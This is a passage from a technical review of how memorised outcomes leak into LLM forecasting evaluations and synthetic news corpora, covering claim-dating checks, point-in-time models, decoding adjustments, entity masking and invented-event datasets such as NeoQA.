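With a date instruction and no search, the leaked share on 1,942 questions whose outcomes the models could have learned was 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the questions described earlier, whose outcomes none of them could have learned, the shares were 0.6%, 0.5% and 0.2%, respectively. These nonzero shares come from invented claims that happened to have late dates, so they estimate the measure's own error.

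A model can score better with a smaller leaked share. Qwen3.5-35B had a leaked share of 58.5% when it estimated the salaries in 137 basketball contracts with a date instruction. A method that reduced this share to 12.8% also made the estimates more accurate.

That method, TimeSPEC, applies the same check while the model is forecasting. The model searches for pages from before the as-of date and drafts a forecast with reasons. A supervisor dates each claim and removes the leaked ones. If it finds any, the model searches again and writes a new draft for a second check. The final forecast uses only the question and the claims that passed. Compared with date-filtered search alone, TimeSPEC reduced the leaked share by 83% to 89% on the 1,942 questions and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

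TimeSPEC blocks leaked claims without removing anything from the model's memory. In one test, Qwen3.5-35B ranked stocks as of December 2019 by their predicted returns over the next six months, which included the start of the pandemic. The rank correlation with the actual order was 0.41 with a date instruction and 0.23 with TimeSPEC, where guessing would be expected to give 0. Zhang and colleagues regard the lower figure as what an analyst without hindsight could have achieved before the pandemic. It might still include some hindsight, since the leaked proportion was 12.2% and the model's memory of the outcome could influence which permitted claims it chose.

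The claim check can run on a news article as is, but the weighting has to change because an article contains no forecast. A researcher would have to give subsets of the article's claims to a separate reader and measure how that reader's forecasts change. The reader must have no memory of the outcome, or that memory will distort the weights. Even then, the check would miss a set of accurate, permitted claims that a generator selected with hindsight.

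It is also hard to tell when a claim could first have been known, because a text can mention a later date without containing later information. Murphy used one model to remove search results containing information from after the as-of date, and a second model to check the filter. The first model removed a page about typical June weather in Dijon because it mentioned June 2025. In all, it removed 320 of the 341 results that the second model labeled as leaks, along with 577 that it labeled as clean. Generated news would raise the same difficulty, since an article dated January 2020 can mention the Olympics planned for that July without leaking anything.

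### Audits of written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and several studies search this text for mentions of later events. Murphy did this for forecasting agents. Li and colleagues did it in the experiment on date instructions described earlier, where GPT-4o's judgements closely matched those of human checkers.

Murphy writes that a lack of explicit future facts in the reasoning "cannot rule out parametric leakage", and Li and colleagues write that their audit misses knowledge that influences a prediction without appearing in the text. High agreement with human readers does not solve this problem, because the humans see the same text and would miss the same things. For example, DeepSeek-V3.1's explanations of its forecasts for November 2008 were hard to fault until Eliseev and Seleznev compared them with those for 2030.

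If an audit finds the outcome in a generator's reasoning for an article, the researcher has good grounds to discard that article, even if the finished text never refers to the outcome. Discarding such articles removes an unknown amount of leakage, and the remaining articles still need a test that does not depend on explicit statements.

### A probe for a news corpus

The design below combines the parts above into a test of generated articles. It does not come from a published study, and its figures are invented for illustration.

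Suppose a generator's knowledge ends in October 2025. The researcher collects yes-or-no questions that resolved between January and June 2025, which the generator may know about, and others that opened and resolved after February 2026, which it cannot. The gap between the two groups allows for an uncertain cutoff. The reader is an older model whose weights were public by December 2024, so it cannot know any of the outcomes. The probe then has four steps:

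1. Ask the generator each question several times without articles.
2. Have it write articles dated before each outcome, and have the reader forecast from them.
3. Have the reader forecast the same questions from real articles of the same dates, taken from a frozen archive.
4. Compare the results for the early and late questions.

| | Early questions | Late questions |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's correct answers without articles | 73% | 55% |
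| Reader's Brier score with real articles | 0.200 | 0.205 |
| Reader's Brier score with generated articles | 0.185 | 0.210 |
| Advantage of generated articles | +0.015 | −0.005 |

The first row estimates how many of the early outcomes the generator has memorized. The generator answers 73% of the early questions correctly, but it also answers 55% of the late ones correctly without access to their outcomes, so some of its early answers are also guesses. If it guesses equally well on both groups, it has memorized (0.73 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or 40%, of the early outcomes.

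The last row estimates how much of that knowledge helps the reader. On the early questions, the generated articles improve the score by 0.015 compared with real ones. On the late questions, they make it 0.005 worse, perhaps because they are vaguer. The difference, 0.020, is the estimated leak. Without it, the reader's expected score on the early generated articles would be 0.205. Full knowledge of an outcome would remove all of that 0.205, and moving the forecast halfway to the truth would remove three-quarters of it. A leak of 0.020 could therefore mean that the articles fully reveal about one outcome in ten, or that they move the forecast halfway to the truth on about 13% of the questions.

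The late questions are a fair comparison only if the generator has similar information about both periods. From its training data alone, it can describe the economy of early 2025 but not that of 2026, so its late articles would be worse even without leakage, and the leakage estimate would be too high. One remedy is to put real headlines from before each as-of date into the prompt for both periods. The result then applies to a corpus written with such headlines, which may leak less than one written from training data alone.

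Another version gives the reader the real articles in both runs and adds the generated ones in only one. This comes closer to measuring leakage as defined, which is what an article adds to the public record. But the generated articles could still help an imperfect reader by repeating or clarifying what the real ones say. The late questions would again show how large that effect is.

### How many questions the probe needs

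Let s be the standard deviation, from one question to the next, of the advantage of generated over real articles, and let d be the leak to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of finding a real leak, the number of questions needed in each period is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

If s is 0.15, the formula gives:

| Leak to detect, in Brier score | Questions in each period |
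|---|---|
| 0.05 | 142 |
| 0.02 | 882 |
| 0.01 | 3,528 |

The example would therefore need 1,764 questions in total. The value of s is a guess, and a pilot with 100 questions would give a better estimate. Averaging several forecasts per question reduces s. Asking several questions about the same event, such as one election, raises the number needed because their results tend to move together.

Selecting early questions whose outcomes the generator recalls can save much of this work. If the whole leak of 0.020 comes from the 40% of outcomes that it recalls, the average leak on those questions is 0.05. The researcher then needs about 142 recalled questions, which requires screening about 355 early questions, and another 142 late questions. Consistent answers over repeated runs would be an imperfect sign that the generator recalls an outcome. The late questions should match the selected early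 ones in subject and press coverage, since the events a generator recalls well are usually prominent.

The regression from Gao, Jiang and Yan offers another check with the same data. For each early question, the researcher records how strongly the generator favors the correct answer, then tests whether generated articles have a larger advantage when it does so more strongly. A positive relationship would suggest that outcomes the generator memorized are reaching the reader. Running the same test on the late questions can show whether the relationship also appears where the generator's correct answers are only good guesses.

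If the probe finds no significant leak, the researcher should report the range of leaks that the data still allow. With 882 questions in each period, an estimate of 0.004 would have a 95% interval from about −0.010 to 0.018. That interval includes zero, but also a leak nearly as large as the one in the example. If two forecasting systems differ by 0.01 on this corpus, leakage could still account for their ranking.

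### What the corpus probe can miss

An older model used as the reader may fail to detect hints that a stronger evaluated system would use, so the estimate is closer to a minimum than to a full measure of the leak. Repeating the test with models of different ability would show whether the estimate grows with ability. The researcher cannot simply use the newest model, because its training data may include the early outcomes.

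Losses from invented developments can cancel out gains from leaks in the average, so the researcher should also look at individual questions, especially those whose outcomes the generator can recall. Large gains on these questions and large losses on others would suggest that the corpus contains both leaks and invented developments.

For some questions, the reader should see a whole month's articles. A probe that shows only one article per question cannot detect leakage through the choice of stories, such as an unusual number of reports about bank deposits shortly before a bank fails. When the reader sees a whole month, the comparison with real articles should use a similar number of stories. Otherwise the generated corpus could score higher just because it covers the subject more often.

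A probe that uses a reader new to the corpus can miss leakage that comes from leaving out events that never happened. If a generator mentions only mergers that later took place, such a reader does not know that a mention is a clue, but a system tuned on the same corpus can learn the pattern. To test for this, the researcher can fit a simple forecasting model on half the early questions, using only whether and how often the articles mention each event, and score it on the other half. Repeating the test on real articles shows how much of the model's success comes from the ordinary bias of news coverage.

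## Generators with dated training data, and masked names and dates

If the generator is a point-in-time model, its training data contains no later outcomes, so researchers don't have to instruct it to leave them out. Researchers who want to keep a current generator can instead adjust its choice of words as it writes, hide the names and dates that trigger recall, or have it only rewrite documents from before the as-of date. Nearly all the evidence on these controls comes from models that read financial news, and none of the studies had a point-in-time model write a news corpus.

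### Models trained only on older text

In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained yearly versions, called vintages, of ChronoGPT, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The first vintage learned from 7 billion tokens of text published before 2000, repeated about ten times. They continued training on each later year's text, saving a copy after each year's text up to 2024. ChronoGPT-Instruct adds instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and answers.

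Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, trained twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each model learned from about 100 billion tokens of web text. The researchers sorted the text by the date Common Crawl collected each page, because a page cannot report events that happened after it was collected. ChronoGPT relies on recorded publication dates, which He and colleagues warn can be wrong for scanned documents.

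In *NoLBERT*, Kakhbod and Li (2025) trained a much smaller model only on text from 1976 to 1995. It fills in missing words and cannot write articles, but their test of its cutoff would also work for a generator. They chose 20 words whose meaning has changed, such as "token", and had GPT-5 write two sentences for each, one using the older sense and one the newer. On average, the model gave the hidden word about 16 times more probability in the older-sense sentence than in the newer one.

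He et al. gave each ChronoGPT vintage a list of US presidents to continue and six sentences about events such as the Brexit referendum to complete. The vintages named the right president in 77 of 78 cases before their cutoffs and 4 of 78 after. All four later successes were Donald Trump's return to office in 2025, which a model can get right by repeating the last name on the list. The vintages completed the event sentences correctly in 74 of 80 cases before the cutoff and none of 76 after. Yan et al. instead measured perplexity on company headlines and found that it began to rise around each model's cutoff.

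A model can also give a correct answer about a later date by accident. NoLBERT gave "president" a probability of 0.45 as the job of George W. Bush, who took office just over five years after its training text ends, and only 0.08 for Barack Obama. Kakhbod and Li attribute this to the first President Bush, who appears in the training text. None of these tests would detect a few misdated articles about a local election in the training text, because they cover only famous people and events, changes in word meaning, or averages over many headlines.

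### Later knowledge in the instruction data

Instruction tuning can undo some of the benefit of dated training data, because recent models or recent annotators wrote most of the available examples. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* took its examples from three public collections, one of them generated by GPT-3. It used GPT-4.1 to screen them for anything that first appeared, or first became important, after 1999, and kept only the roughly 425,000 examples that GPT-4.1 passed with full confidence. The paper acknowledges that this filter can make mistakes, but no tuned vintage correctly named a later president or event.

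The published answers contain one possible trace of later text. The models had to name the AI assistant whose release in 2022 was a milestone. Before instruction tuning, the 2010 and 2015 vintages answered "AIBO", Sony's robot dog. After tuning, the 2010 vintage answered "The Language Model" and the 2015 vintage "AI Language Model". Researchers used the term "language model" long before 2000, so these answers don't prove a leak. However, "AI language model" is a stock phrase in chatbot answers, and a filter for recent events and products could easily miss it.

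The filter also meant that every vintage learned from the same pre-2000 examples, and the study suggests that this tied them all to an older style of language. They may have lost facts as well. Before tuning, every vintage from 2009 onwards named Obama as the president who took office in 2009. After tuning, all the vintages from 2015 to 2024 repeated George W. Bush instead, an error that would put the wrong president in generated articles.

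Yan and colleagues had a current model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, turn documents from each year into questions and answers, using only words from the source document and a fixed list of connecting words, such as conjunctions and pronouns. A script rejected every pair that broke this rule, which left about 60,000 pairs a year. They conclude that the pairs contain no information beyond the source. This is slightly too strong, because the model could rearrange the same words into a different claim, and another recent model chose which documents to use. Still, a script that checks every word is a stricter control than a model's judgment about what looks anachronistic.

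### A point-in-time model as a news writer

These models write poorly by current standards. An automatic judge comparing answers to the same requests preferred the 1999 vintage of ChronoGPT-Instruct to Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small 2024 chat model, in only 12.6% of cases, and the 2024 vintage in 16.8%. Qwen had trained on about 31 times as much text. DatedGPT's 2024 vintage beat ChronoGPT-Instruct in 81% of direct comparisons, but it scored 23.7% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options gives 25%.

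For news, the more serious problem is that the generator can invent facts. When Yan and colleagues asked the 2024 vintage about Claude Code, a product released in February 2025, it produced a false answer. A point-in-time generator would do the same with any company or product missing from its training data. Articles from models of this size can also contain errors like the Welsh birthplace that one-billion-parameter models gave Taylor Swift in the earlier experiment. Such errors could make the corpus a bad test of forecasting even if it had no leakage.

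Because the cutoffs are yearly, the generator can also lack news from the months just before an article's date. For an article dated October 2019, the latest safe vintage ends in December 2018, so a researcher would have to supply headlines from the ten missing months. Few would fit, because ChronoGPT handles at most 1,792 tokens at once and Yan and colleagues trained DatedGPT on passages of 2,048. That leaves roughly 1,400 words for the instructions, the headlines and the finished article together.

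A larger model would write better. Yan and colleagues also tested PIT-4B, a point-in-time series with four billion parameters, and tuning it on their dated examples raised its average benchmark score from 40.3 to 44.0. But both cost and a lack of data stand in the way of a point-in-time model of current quality. Developers collected much of the text used to train today's models only recently, and a model for 2005 could not use it.

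### How much later training improves news-based trading

Whether the loss in quality is worthwhile depends on how much leakage the dated training data prevents. Yan and colleagues estimated this by using DatedGPT to label 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the share price. They labelled the headlines twice, using the vintage from the year before each headline in the clean version and the 2024 vintage for all headlines in the other.

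The table shows how many basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher the next day's return was when the label was one standard deviation better. It also gives the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio that bought shares with good news and sold shares with bad news.

| Model | Return effect, earlier vintages | Return effect, 2024 vintage | Sharpe ratio, earlier vintages | Sharpe ratio, 2024 vintage |
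|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 28.3 | 33.0 | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| PIT-4B, base model | 29.6 | 32.7 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| ChronoGPT-Instruct | 5.8 | 0.0 | 0.59 | 1.22 |

For DatedGPT, later training raised the return effect by 17% and the Sharpe ratio by 14%. He et al. found a much smaller effect. From 2008 to mid-2023, real-time vintages of ChronoGPT and its sister model ChronoBERT reached Sharpe ratios of 4.92 and 4.80, compared with 4.90 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data ran to December 2023. They concluded that look-ahead bias in this task is modest.

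Much of the disagreement between the two studies probably comes from how they used the models. DatedGPT answered "good" or "bad" directly, so anything it had memorized about a company could directly affect the answer. He and colleagues converted the headlines into lists of numbers and fitted a regression relating those numbers to returns in earlier months. Having memorized that a share rose on a particular day would help this forecast only if it changed the numbers in a way that had also accompanied higher returns in the past. He and colleagues point out that the regression can also compensate for a weaker model's poorer interpretation of the headlines.

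Training on later text can also worsen a model's performance, which may hide part of the leakage. In the ChronoGPT study, the real-time vintage did better than most later ones. He et al. suggest that later models interpret an expression such as "supply-chain disruptions" with a meaning the expression acquired after the text was written. A small net difference between vintages could therefore combine a gain from remembered outcomes with a loss from misread language.

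DatedGPT's gap may partly reflect later vintages being more capable in general, since the average benchmark score rose from 39.4 for the 2013 vintage to 41.8 for the 2024 vintage. Yan and colleagues think this improvement is unlikely to matter, because PIT-4B's clean vintages performed steadily after 2014.

They also report a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points, which is easy to misread as an addition to the 28.3. It comes from a regression of returns on the clean label f and on the difference between the later label b and f:

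r = β₁f + β₂(b − f) + other terms

The premium is β₂, scaled to one standard deviation of the difference. Rearranging gives r = (β₁ − β₂)f + β₂b, so β₂ is the weight on the later label when the regression also includes the clean one. Even without leakage, that weight would be positive if the two labels had independent errors, because the second label would still add information. Running the same regression with two clean vintages would show how much of the 26.4 comes from this effect.

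ChronoGPT adds little evidence either way in this test. The 2024 vintage of ChronoGPT-Instruct gave nearly the same label to every headline, so its return effect is zero. In its own study, with a different prompt, the real-time version had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 for Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat and 1.76 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. At least 54% to 62% of the apparent predictability therefore remains without leakage. The rest could come from leakage, or from the other models reading better because they were trained on far more text.

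All these figures measure reader leakage when predicting the next day's return from short headlines. A generator writes whole articles about outcomes that may be months away and that the press covered heavily, so a modest bias in these tests does not mean that a current generator would leak little.

### Adjusting a current model word by word

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, keep a large current model and correct it with two small ones. Their method, divergence decoding, has four steps:

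1. Train one small model on text the large model should forget, and another on text it should retain.
2. Before each new token, have all three models score every possible next token.
3. Add to the large model's score the retain model's score minus the forget model's, multiplied by a strength α.
4. Convert the adjusted scores to probabilities and choose the next token as usual.

In terms of probabilities, with L for the large model, R for the retain model and F for the forget model, the result is

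adjusted probability of x ∝ L(x) · [R(x) / F(x)]^α

Suppose a sentence begins "The main risk to factories next year is a", and only two words can follow. The large model gives "pandemic" 40% and "strike" 60%. The forget model gives them 50% each, and the retain model gives them 5% and 95%. With α at 1, the weights become 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.04 and 0.60 × 1.9 = 1.14, so "pandemic" falls to 3.4%. With α at 2, it falls to 0.2%. A second version of the method bans the k tokens with the highest probability under the forget model relative to the retain model.

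For their main financial test, Merchant and Levy started with 294 large company mergers and kept the 41 that Gemma 3 27B had memorized and the smaller Gemma 3 4B had not. They divided these into a group to forget and a group to retain, and trained copies of the small model on questions and answers about each group. They then prompted the large model to name companies the buyer might consider, as if it were the end of the year before the deal. It named the deals in the forget group significantly less often. The large model's MMLU score fell only from 77.9% to 77.6% with the first version of the method, and to 75.1% with the second.

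This is good evidence that the method can suppress facts the researcher has listed, but it does not show that the method can make a model forget everything after a given date. Both groups contained deals from the whole period from 2010 onwards, so the first test had no cutoff year. In a second test, on airline shares, the text to forget was from 2014 to 2016 and the text to retain was from 2022 to 2024, whereas a dated corpus requires the model to forget the later text and retain the earlier.

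For news, the natural pair would be two vintages of a point-in-time model, one with training data that ends before the as-of date and one with data that ends years later. The difference between their predictions would be used to lower the probability of wording that became common after that date, including worried language about suppliers that no list of forbidden words would contain. In principle, this could reduce slanted emphasis as well as outright statements about later events. Nobody appears to have tested it on news writing.

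All three models must divide text into the same tokens, and the researcher needs the large model's scores, which usually requires open weights. The small models must also predict text in the same format as the large one. Merchant and Levy warn that if the small models predict, say, a ticker symbol where the large model is about to write a company name, the correction is mostly noise. Running two 4-billion-parameter models alongside a 27-billion-parameter model adds about 30% to the computation for each token.

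### Masking names and dates

A model that remembers what happened to a company may not use that memory if the text does not identify the company. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, tested this with GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021. They replaced the names of each company and its main products with "Blahblahblah". The model then judged whether each headline was good or bad for the share price, and a simulated portfolio traded on its answers.

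The original headlines earned less in the period before the cutoff, when they should have earned more if remembered returns had been the main influence. The table gives the average daily return in basis points.

| Headlines | Period | Original | Masked | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | 2015 to September 2021 | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters | 2015 to September 2021 | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
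| Collected from the web | October 2021 to 2022 | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | October 2021 to 2022 | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

Glasserman and Lin describe a distraction effect, in which a model's general knowledge about a company interferes with its interpretation of news about that company. When Pfizer agreed to buy Allergan for $160 billion, the model rated the original headline bad for Allergan's shares and the masked one good. The shares rose 6% on the news. The deal collapsed six months later, and the model may have learned about that in training, which would have made its short-term forecast worse.

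The comparison therefore measures the gain from remembered returns minus the harm from distraction. A result near zero could mean that neither effect exists or that they cancel out. Distraction is also a risk in generated news. A generator that associates Allergan with a failed merger may write a negative article about the announcement. A system that predicts the next day's return from that article would then do worse than one given a real report.

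Masking can also remove information that a reader needs. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) had a model rate the sentiment of earnings calls and compared the ratings with share returns around the day of the call. The loss of information did more damage than look-ahead bias, particularly when the masking removed numbers and objects as well as names. A headline missing one company name keeps most of its meaning, which may be why Glasserman and Lin saw no such loss before the cutoff.

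Engelberg, Manela, Mullins and colleagues developed a more thorough method called entity neutering. One language model masks the identifying terms in an article and paraphrases the rest, then a second model tries to name the company. The process repeats until the second model fails. In a sample of over 500,000 neutered financial news articles, ChatGPT and other models identified the company no more often than chance. When they failed to identify it, sentiment ratings of the original and neutered articles agreed more than 90% of the time and predicted returns about equally well.

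The researchers treat the remaining difference in predictive power as an upper bound on look-ahead bias, which holds if neutering can only remove useful information. If the company's name also distracts the model, as Glasserman and Lin found, the model predicts less accurately from the original articles than it otherwise would, and the true bias could be larger than the difference.

Masking is much less effective against recent models. Dehkordi and colleagues removed names, ticker symbols, people, dates and price moves from 400 summaries of company news from the third quarter of 2025, then asked models to pick the company from four of similar size in the same sector. Commercial models released in October 2026 were right 62% to 74% of the time, and one open-weight model was right 32% of the time. A guess based only on how much news each company usually gets would be right 28% of the time.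 A drug approval or a store count can be enough to identify a company.

The results may differ from those for entity neutering because Dehkordi and colleagues did not paraphrase until recognition failed, because their summaries also described the company's recent performance, or because their models were newer. An article that passed a recognition test in 2025 may well fail it with a model from late 2026, so a researcher should repeat the test with the system under evaluation.

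A model can recognize a company without remembering its returns. One of the strongest models did not forecast better when it was shown the real names. The open-weight model that barely recognized the companies showed the same pattern of predicting overnight price moves but not the moves after the market opened. Dehkordi and colleagues add that these results do not directly test memorization.

Dates are at least as hard to hide, since a model in the earlier audit of undated inputs could usually identify the exact month.

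Masking the finished articles in a generated corpus can reduce reader leakage but not generator leakage, because a hint about failing deposits stays in the text even after the bank's name is removed. To reduce generator leakage, a researcher has to mask what the generator reads. For example, the generator could rewrite real articles about "Company A" in "Month 1", and a program could then restore the real names and dates. This doesn't work for a generator that writes from only a date and topic, because it needs both to write the article.

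### Rewriting documents from before the as-of date

In grounded generation, the generator may only rewrite documents that the researcher supplies, all from before the as-of date. Kakhbod and Li argue that large current models carry limited risk in tasks such as summarizing, where the answer is in the supplied text, as long as researchers prompt them carefully and check the results. The risk is greater when the task requires a prediction that goes beyond the text.

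The method Yan and colleagues used for instruction data could also produce news. A researcher would take articles from a frozen archive, have a current model rewrite them, and reject any output containing a name, number or other content word that is not in the sources. An article based on reports from September 2019 could not mention COVID-19. It also could not give the year's final growth figure or report a merger the generator invented, unless the necessary words were in the sources. The generator needs little knowledge of its own, so this control suits a strong current model better than a weak point-in-time one.

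This rule greatly weakens two of the usual reasons for generating news. Articles that reuse their sources' words may raise the same copyright problems as the originals, and the method cannot fill a gap in the archive for a question that the press barely covered. Allowing synonyms would make the articles more independent of the sources, but the check would then need a model to decide whether a new word adds a claim.

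The rule also doesn't control which documents the generator uses. Suppose an archive for February 2023 holds 1,000 business stories, of which 40 concern bank deposits. A random sample of 50 would contain about two stories on deposits. If a current model picks the 50 most important stories and includes twelve on deposits, every rewritten article can be faithful to its source, but the selection can still reflect knowledge of Silicon Valley Bank's later failure. The researcher should therefore draw the documents at random, or by a rule that uses only information from the time, such as each story's position on the page.

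Emphasis within an article is harder to control. A source may mention a supplier's cash problems in its ninth paragraph, and the generator can move them to the headline without adding any facts. The prompt can encourage this. *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (Cao, Jiang and Xu, 2026) found that telling a model its output would help predict returns or earnings biased its measures of sentiment and competition, which were supposed to be independent of their use. The paper studied ratings, not articles, but it would be sensible to keep the forecasting questions, and any mention of forecasting, out of the generator's prompt.

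Asking the model to remove its own slant is unlikely to be enough. In *Can Large Language Models (or Humans) Disentangle Text?*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues had language models rewrite texts to remove their sentiment while keeping the rest of the content. Machine-learning classifiers could still detect the original sentiment. An evaluated system trained on many articles from one generator might likewise pick up a slant that a human editor would miss.

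Stricter rules could require the generator to keep the facts in their original order, cover every paragraph of the source, and stay within a fixed proportion of the source's length. These rules make the articles duller and closer to copies, but they leave the generator fewer choices that hindsight could influence.

Grounding also makes the remaining leak easier to measure, because each generated article can be compared with its source. A researcher can use the corpus probe described earlier to test whether an older reader forecasts better with both the source and the rewritten version than with the source alone. To detect leakage through selection, the researcher would also have to compare the chosen documents with a random sample from the same archive.

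## News about invented events

A model cannot directly recall the outcomes of invented events unless it has been trained on the corpus. But a generator can still base its stories on real events, and an evaluated system can still guess what a generator would make up. The studies below tested models on generated text, but none tested forecasting.

### How GPT-4o wrote a fictional world

GPT-4o wrote all of NeoQA, the question-answering dataset by Glockner and colleagues. It first produced 4,000 one-sentence story ideas, ten for each of 20 event types in each of 20 news genres. The researchers drew 15 of these at random, and each became a timeline of ten events. Every event went through the same cycle:

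1. GPT-4o writes a ten-sentence outline from a one-sentence summary and the record of earlier events, then adds details until the outline has 20 to 30 sentences.
2. A script looks up every new name in Wikipedia, and GPT-4o replaces any name that has a match.
3. GPT-4o proposes several different next events, and the script picks one at random.
4. GPT-4o writes three mutually exclusive versions of that next event, and the script again picks one at random.

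For each event, GPT-4o then wrote twelve articles, three in each of four styles: progressive, conservative, objective and sensational. Each article covers only some of the outline's sentences. Its prompt contained those sentences and some background on the people and organisations, but not the record of what they did in other events. This guards against the kind of leak through the prompt seen in the role-playing experiment described earlier.

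One timeline begins on 15 March 2024, when a dessert restaurant called Amber Glaze Delights opens in the invented city of Alveris. It draws over 500 visitors on its first day, and a food blogger, Selvia Renek, praises its panna cotta. On 10 April Renek publishes an investigation into the restaurant's suppliers. A hashtag about the scandal attracts more than 2,000 posts within a day, and residents start a petition and a boycott. By early July the coverage is about audit findings and a proposed ethical certification scheme for the local food trade. Renek asks whether the scheme is robust enough, and a public forum follows on 10 July. On 1 August she reports that the scheme has launched as a self-certification program.

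No model could have learned these invented events in training, but they follow a familiar course of accusation, boycott, audit and promised reform. The script rejected one continuation in which the restaurant suspended operations for an internal audit, yet audit findings still appeared in the timeline by 3 July. They may come from a different audit, but they show that a generator can return to an idea rejected in an earlier draw.

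### Whether the random draw prevents retelling

A generator might write about an invented bank that loses money on bonds, suffers a run and fails within two days. A reader that recognises Silicon Valley Bank could correctly predict that the government will guarantee all the deposits. Glockner and colleagues added the random draws to prevent such retellings, because each draw can make the story diverge from the real events that the generator learned.

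The paper argues for the draws but reports no test of them. In the best case for the method, where exactly one of the three versions matches the real story at every step, a timeline would follow the real story through all nine draws with a probability of 1 in 3⁹, or 1 in 19,683.

That assumption is probably wrong. The prompt for the three versions specifies "subtle changes" and requires all of them to keep the same topic, main character, date and level of impact, and to stay good or bad news. The versions of the invented bank story might differ only in which branch has the longest queue. The earlier draw among several different developments probably changes the story more.

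A simple test would be to generate some timelines with the draws and some without, then ask a strong model which real event each one resembles. If the draws work, independent judges should accept fewer of the model's matches for the timelines generated with them.

### What NeoQA measures

Many NeoQA questions require a reader to combine facts from two articles. One asks what the author of the investigation into the restaurant questioned about the certification scheme. The reader must learn from one article that Renek wrote the investigation, and from another that she doubted whether the scheme could address systemic problems. Other questions ask how much time passed between two events. The reader chooses among seven options, including that the question has no answer.

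GPT-4o wrote 2,639 questions of these two kinds. Glockner and colleagues then gave it only the outline sentences behind each question and discarded the 926 questions it failed to answer correctly. They removed another 196 because the question revealed a date the reader was supposed to find, which left 1,517. On a sample of 350 questions, including some with no answer, the majority of three human annotators agreed with the intended response 94% of the time. The first filter is sensible, but it keeps the questions GPT-4o can answer, so it may favour models that process text in a similar way.

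The table shows how often two models responded correctly. Guessing would give 14.3%. The GPT-4 Turbo figures come from a sample of 499 cases.

| Question | Correct response | Qwen2.5 32B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combines two facts, all evidence supplied | Answer | 79.4% | 88% |
| Time between events, all evidence supplied | Answer | 67.3% | 84% |
| Combines two facts, evidence missing | Decline | 41.7% | 25.3% |
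| Time between events, evidence missing | Decline | 62.1% | 58% |
| Contains a false premise | Decline | 38.6% | 15% |
| Asks for a detail the articles don't give | Decline | 26.7% | 15% |

Both models were much better at finding an answer than at noticing that there was none. The hardest missing-evidence cases included the answer but not the link to it, for example because nothing identified Renek as the author of the investigation. Across the seven open models tested, 69.7% to 90.7% of the errors in these cases were answers that would have been right with full evidence.

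If a model fills in a missing fact in a test on real news, it may have remembered that fact, but NeoQA's events are invented, so there the model must have guessed. Developers can therefore check whether a forecasting agent treats guesses as established facts, a fault worth fixing, without needing any real outcomes.

### Correct answers without the articles

Glockner and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo answer NeoQA questions without any articles, as in their quiz on real news. The questions had four answer choices and no way to decline, so guessing would score about 25%. The model scored 24.4% on questions about time spans and 53.6% on questions that combine two facts. A model that knew 38% of the answers to the two-fact questions and guessed the rest would also score about 53.6%.

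Memory cannot explain this, because the tested version of GPT-4 Turbo is older than GPT-4o, which wrote the dataset. Glockner and colleagues found no obvious giveaways in the questions. They suggest that GPT-4 Turbo benefits because the text came from a similar distribution of words, so it also assigns a high probability to answers that GPT-4o made up.

Some questions may simply be easier than they look, because the wrong options can be eliminated as implausible. In one published example, the question is which problem mentioned by a clinic administrator an app could reduce. Three of the options are difficulties with the app or its introduction, such as doubts about its encryption. The fourth, a shortage of resources caused by delays in finding norovirus hotspots, is the only one that an app collecting health data would plausibly solve. This kind of elimination would not help with another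 example, which offers four percentages for an increase in voter turnout.

Glockner and colleagues ran this test only with GPT-4 Turbo, which comes from the same developer as the generator. Running it with an unrelated model would help separate the two explanations. If that model also scored about 54%, the questions would be at fault, while a score close to 25% would make the similarity between reader and generator the likelier cause. Any synthetic split about invented events needs a no-article baseline for every evaluated system, since a system that scores 60% with the articles might score 50% without them.

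### Invented events in the real future

Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, set invented events in the real world between 2030 and 2035. Their dataset, ParallelEvents, is used to test ways of teaching a model new facts. It contains 41 events, each stored as a graph of linked facts. Most are natural disasters. Others include a film, an economic crisis, a British general election and the 2034 football World Cup, which has 47,748 facts.

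Zheng and colleagues created each event by giving a language model the structure of similar real events and having it fill in new details. They kept facts already known about scheduled events, such as a tournament's venue. Two annotators then looked for contradictions, such as one coach in charge of two teams or a typhoon too severe for its stated wind speed. They discarded and regenerated 26.67% of the events, and edited about 35% of the entities in the rest by hand. The work took about 350 hours, or more than eight hours per event. NeoQA relied mostly on automatic checks and acknowledges that inconsistencies may remain.

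Zheng and colleagues use Wikipedia to estimate how much existing knowledge an invented fact might disturb. They count the pages that mention both the fact's subject and its original object. If a dataset moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania, for example, they count the pages that mention both the United Kingdom and Europe, and find 120,340. In two older datasets of altered facts, 38.43% and 10.16% of the pairs appeared together on at least 1,000 pages, compared with only 0.39% in ParallelEvents.

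The measure is good evidence that the invented facts rarely contradict what a model has learned, but it does not show that a reader needs the articles to answer the questions. Half the players in the invented World Cup are real, so a model may already know their nationalities and how good they are. Some questions are also about consequences, such as what a disaster does to insurance premiums, and general knowledge can provide much of the answer.

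### How the protection wears off

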